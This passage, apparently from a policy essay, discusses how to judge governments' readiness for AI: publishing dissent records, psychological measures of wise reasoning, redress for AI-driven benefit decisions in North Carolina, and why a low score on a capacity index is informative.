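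Institutions should also hear dissent, but publishing a record of it can discourage it. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later confirmed that conformity rose, but also found that less experienced members came better prepared. For an AI regulator, it may be safer to record whether staff have a protected way to object and whether managers answer objections, without publishing who said what.

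### Measuring wise reasoning in individuals

Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom more directly. Grossmann (2024), in *Wisdom*, describes it as sound judgment in complex situations and says that wise people recognise the limits of their knowledge, consider different perspectives and reflect on themselves.

In *Reasoning about Social Conflicts Improves into Old Age* (2010), Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked Americans of different ages to read about conflicts between groups or individuals and say how the conflicts might develop. Raters scored the answers for qualities like seeing several points of view, expecting change, admitting uncertainty and looking for compromise. People over 60 scored higher than younger adults, even though some other mental abilities decline with age.

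Grossmann and Ethan Kross found in 2014 that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own, and that the gap disappeared when they considered their own case from an outsider's perspective. In 2017 Justin Brienza and Grossmann reported that Americans of higher social class reasoned less wisely about personal conflicts. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that people with more education and money don't necessarily show better judgment.

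The philosopher Jason Swartwood doubts that such studies measure practical wisdom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that data alone can't define wisdom because it is an ideal of how people ought to reason and live. For example, giving credit for compromise assumes that compromise is good, but sometimes one side is right. Being able to see another person's point of view doesn't prove wisdom either, since a skilled fraudster may be excellent at seeing a victim's.

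These methods would only partly carry over to institutions. Researchers could score a regulator's published decisions on whether they state uncertainties, consider alternatives and describe the effects on different groups. But a team of lawyers may have written the document after a minister had decided, whereas Grossmann's participants had to reason on the spot. A regulator that knew the criteria could also add a paragraph on uncertainty to every decision. Minutes and early drafts would be better evidence than the final text. The finding about distance suggests that outsiders might review an agency's mistakes more wisely than its staff, but a study of individuals thinking about their partners can't establish that.

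### Rules and the lives people lead

Redress is the sign that matters most directly to the people AI affects. If an AI system wrongly denies somebody a benefit, they need to find out, challenge the decision and get it corrected. Sen uses two Sanskrit words for justice to distinguish proper rules and institutions (*niti*) from what those institutions deliver in people's lives (*nyaya*), and most indicators of governance capacity measure *niti*.

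Gaikwad and colleagues apply the distinction to AI by asking who a law or policy affects, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the problem. In North Carolina, they found that rules requiring agencies to list and monitor their AI systems had taken effect, while AI-specific ways to challenge or correct a decision were still only recommendations. Someone denied public assistance can use an ordinary appeal, but a person who doesn't know that AI was involved has little reason to question its role.

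Part of the explanation is legal. A governor can order agencies to make an inventory, but usually only the legislature can give the public enforceable rights. Gaikwad and colleagues observe that statutory rights take longer to create but last longer than executive policies, which a later administration can quickly withdraw. A measure of regulatory lag would therefore favour the less durable protection.

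They also warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which an inventory and a public plan win trust before anyone can use them to correct a mistake. They don't show that this happened in North Carolina, but they explain how to check. Starting in March 2027, the state plans to tell benefits claimants about its use of AI. If those notices reach claimants and point them to an appeal, the state was probably building protection in stages. If officials instead cite the plan as a reason to wait, the warning will look justified.

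This test is better than counting laws, but it doesn't measure *nyaya* in Sen's sense. Gaikwad and colleagues concede that they could not yet observe outcomes, so they checked whether people had ways to complain. They interviewed no residents. A complaints office can exist and never overturn a decision. To learn how the rules affect people, researchers would have to follow a sample of claimants and record how many received notice, understood it, complained and got an error corrected.

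### Why a low score can still count

The strongest defence of indicators also comes from Aristotle, who wrote that practical wisdom is not the same as cleverness but "does not exist without this faculty." A government may know exactly what to do about a dangerous model and be unable to do it, because it has no access to the model, nobody who can test it and no power to restrict it. Good judgment could not help officials in Canberra during the day and a half before anyone saw OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

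If readiness for AI requires both capacity and wisdom, a low score on a capacity index is stronger evidence that a government is unready than a high score is that it is ready. Suppose that 50 of 100 governments have enough capacity, and that 40% have good judgment, whatever their capacity. Then 20 governments have both and are ready. Suppose also that the index gives high scores to 45 of the 50 capable governments and mistakenly to five of the others.

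| Score | Governments | Ready | Share ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Low | 50 | 2 | 4% |

Most countries with high scores are not ready, so a high score doesn't prove wisdom. The index misclassifies a tenth of the countries, but a low score still makes readiness very unlikely.

This defence works only if a low score reflects a real lack of capacity. Researchers may have missed a regulator that publishes little, and a small country can rely on an ally's evaluator instead of building its own. Borrowed capacity is less secure, as Britain learned when it lost early access to American models. A low scorer should therefore be able to show what the index missed, ideally in a drill where its officials must obtain a model, find a fault in it and get somebody to act.
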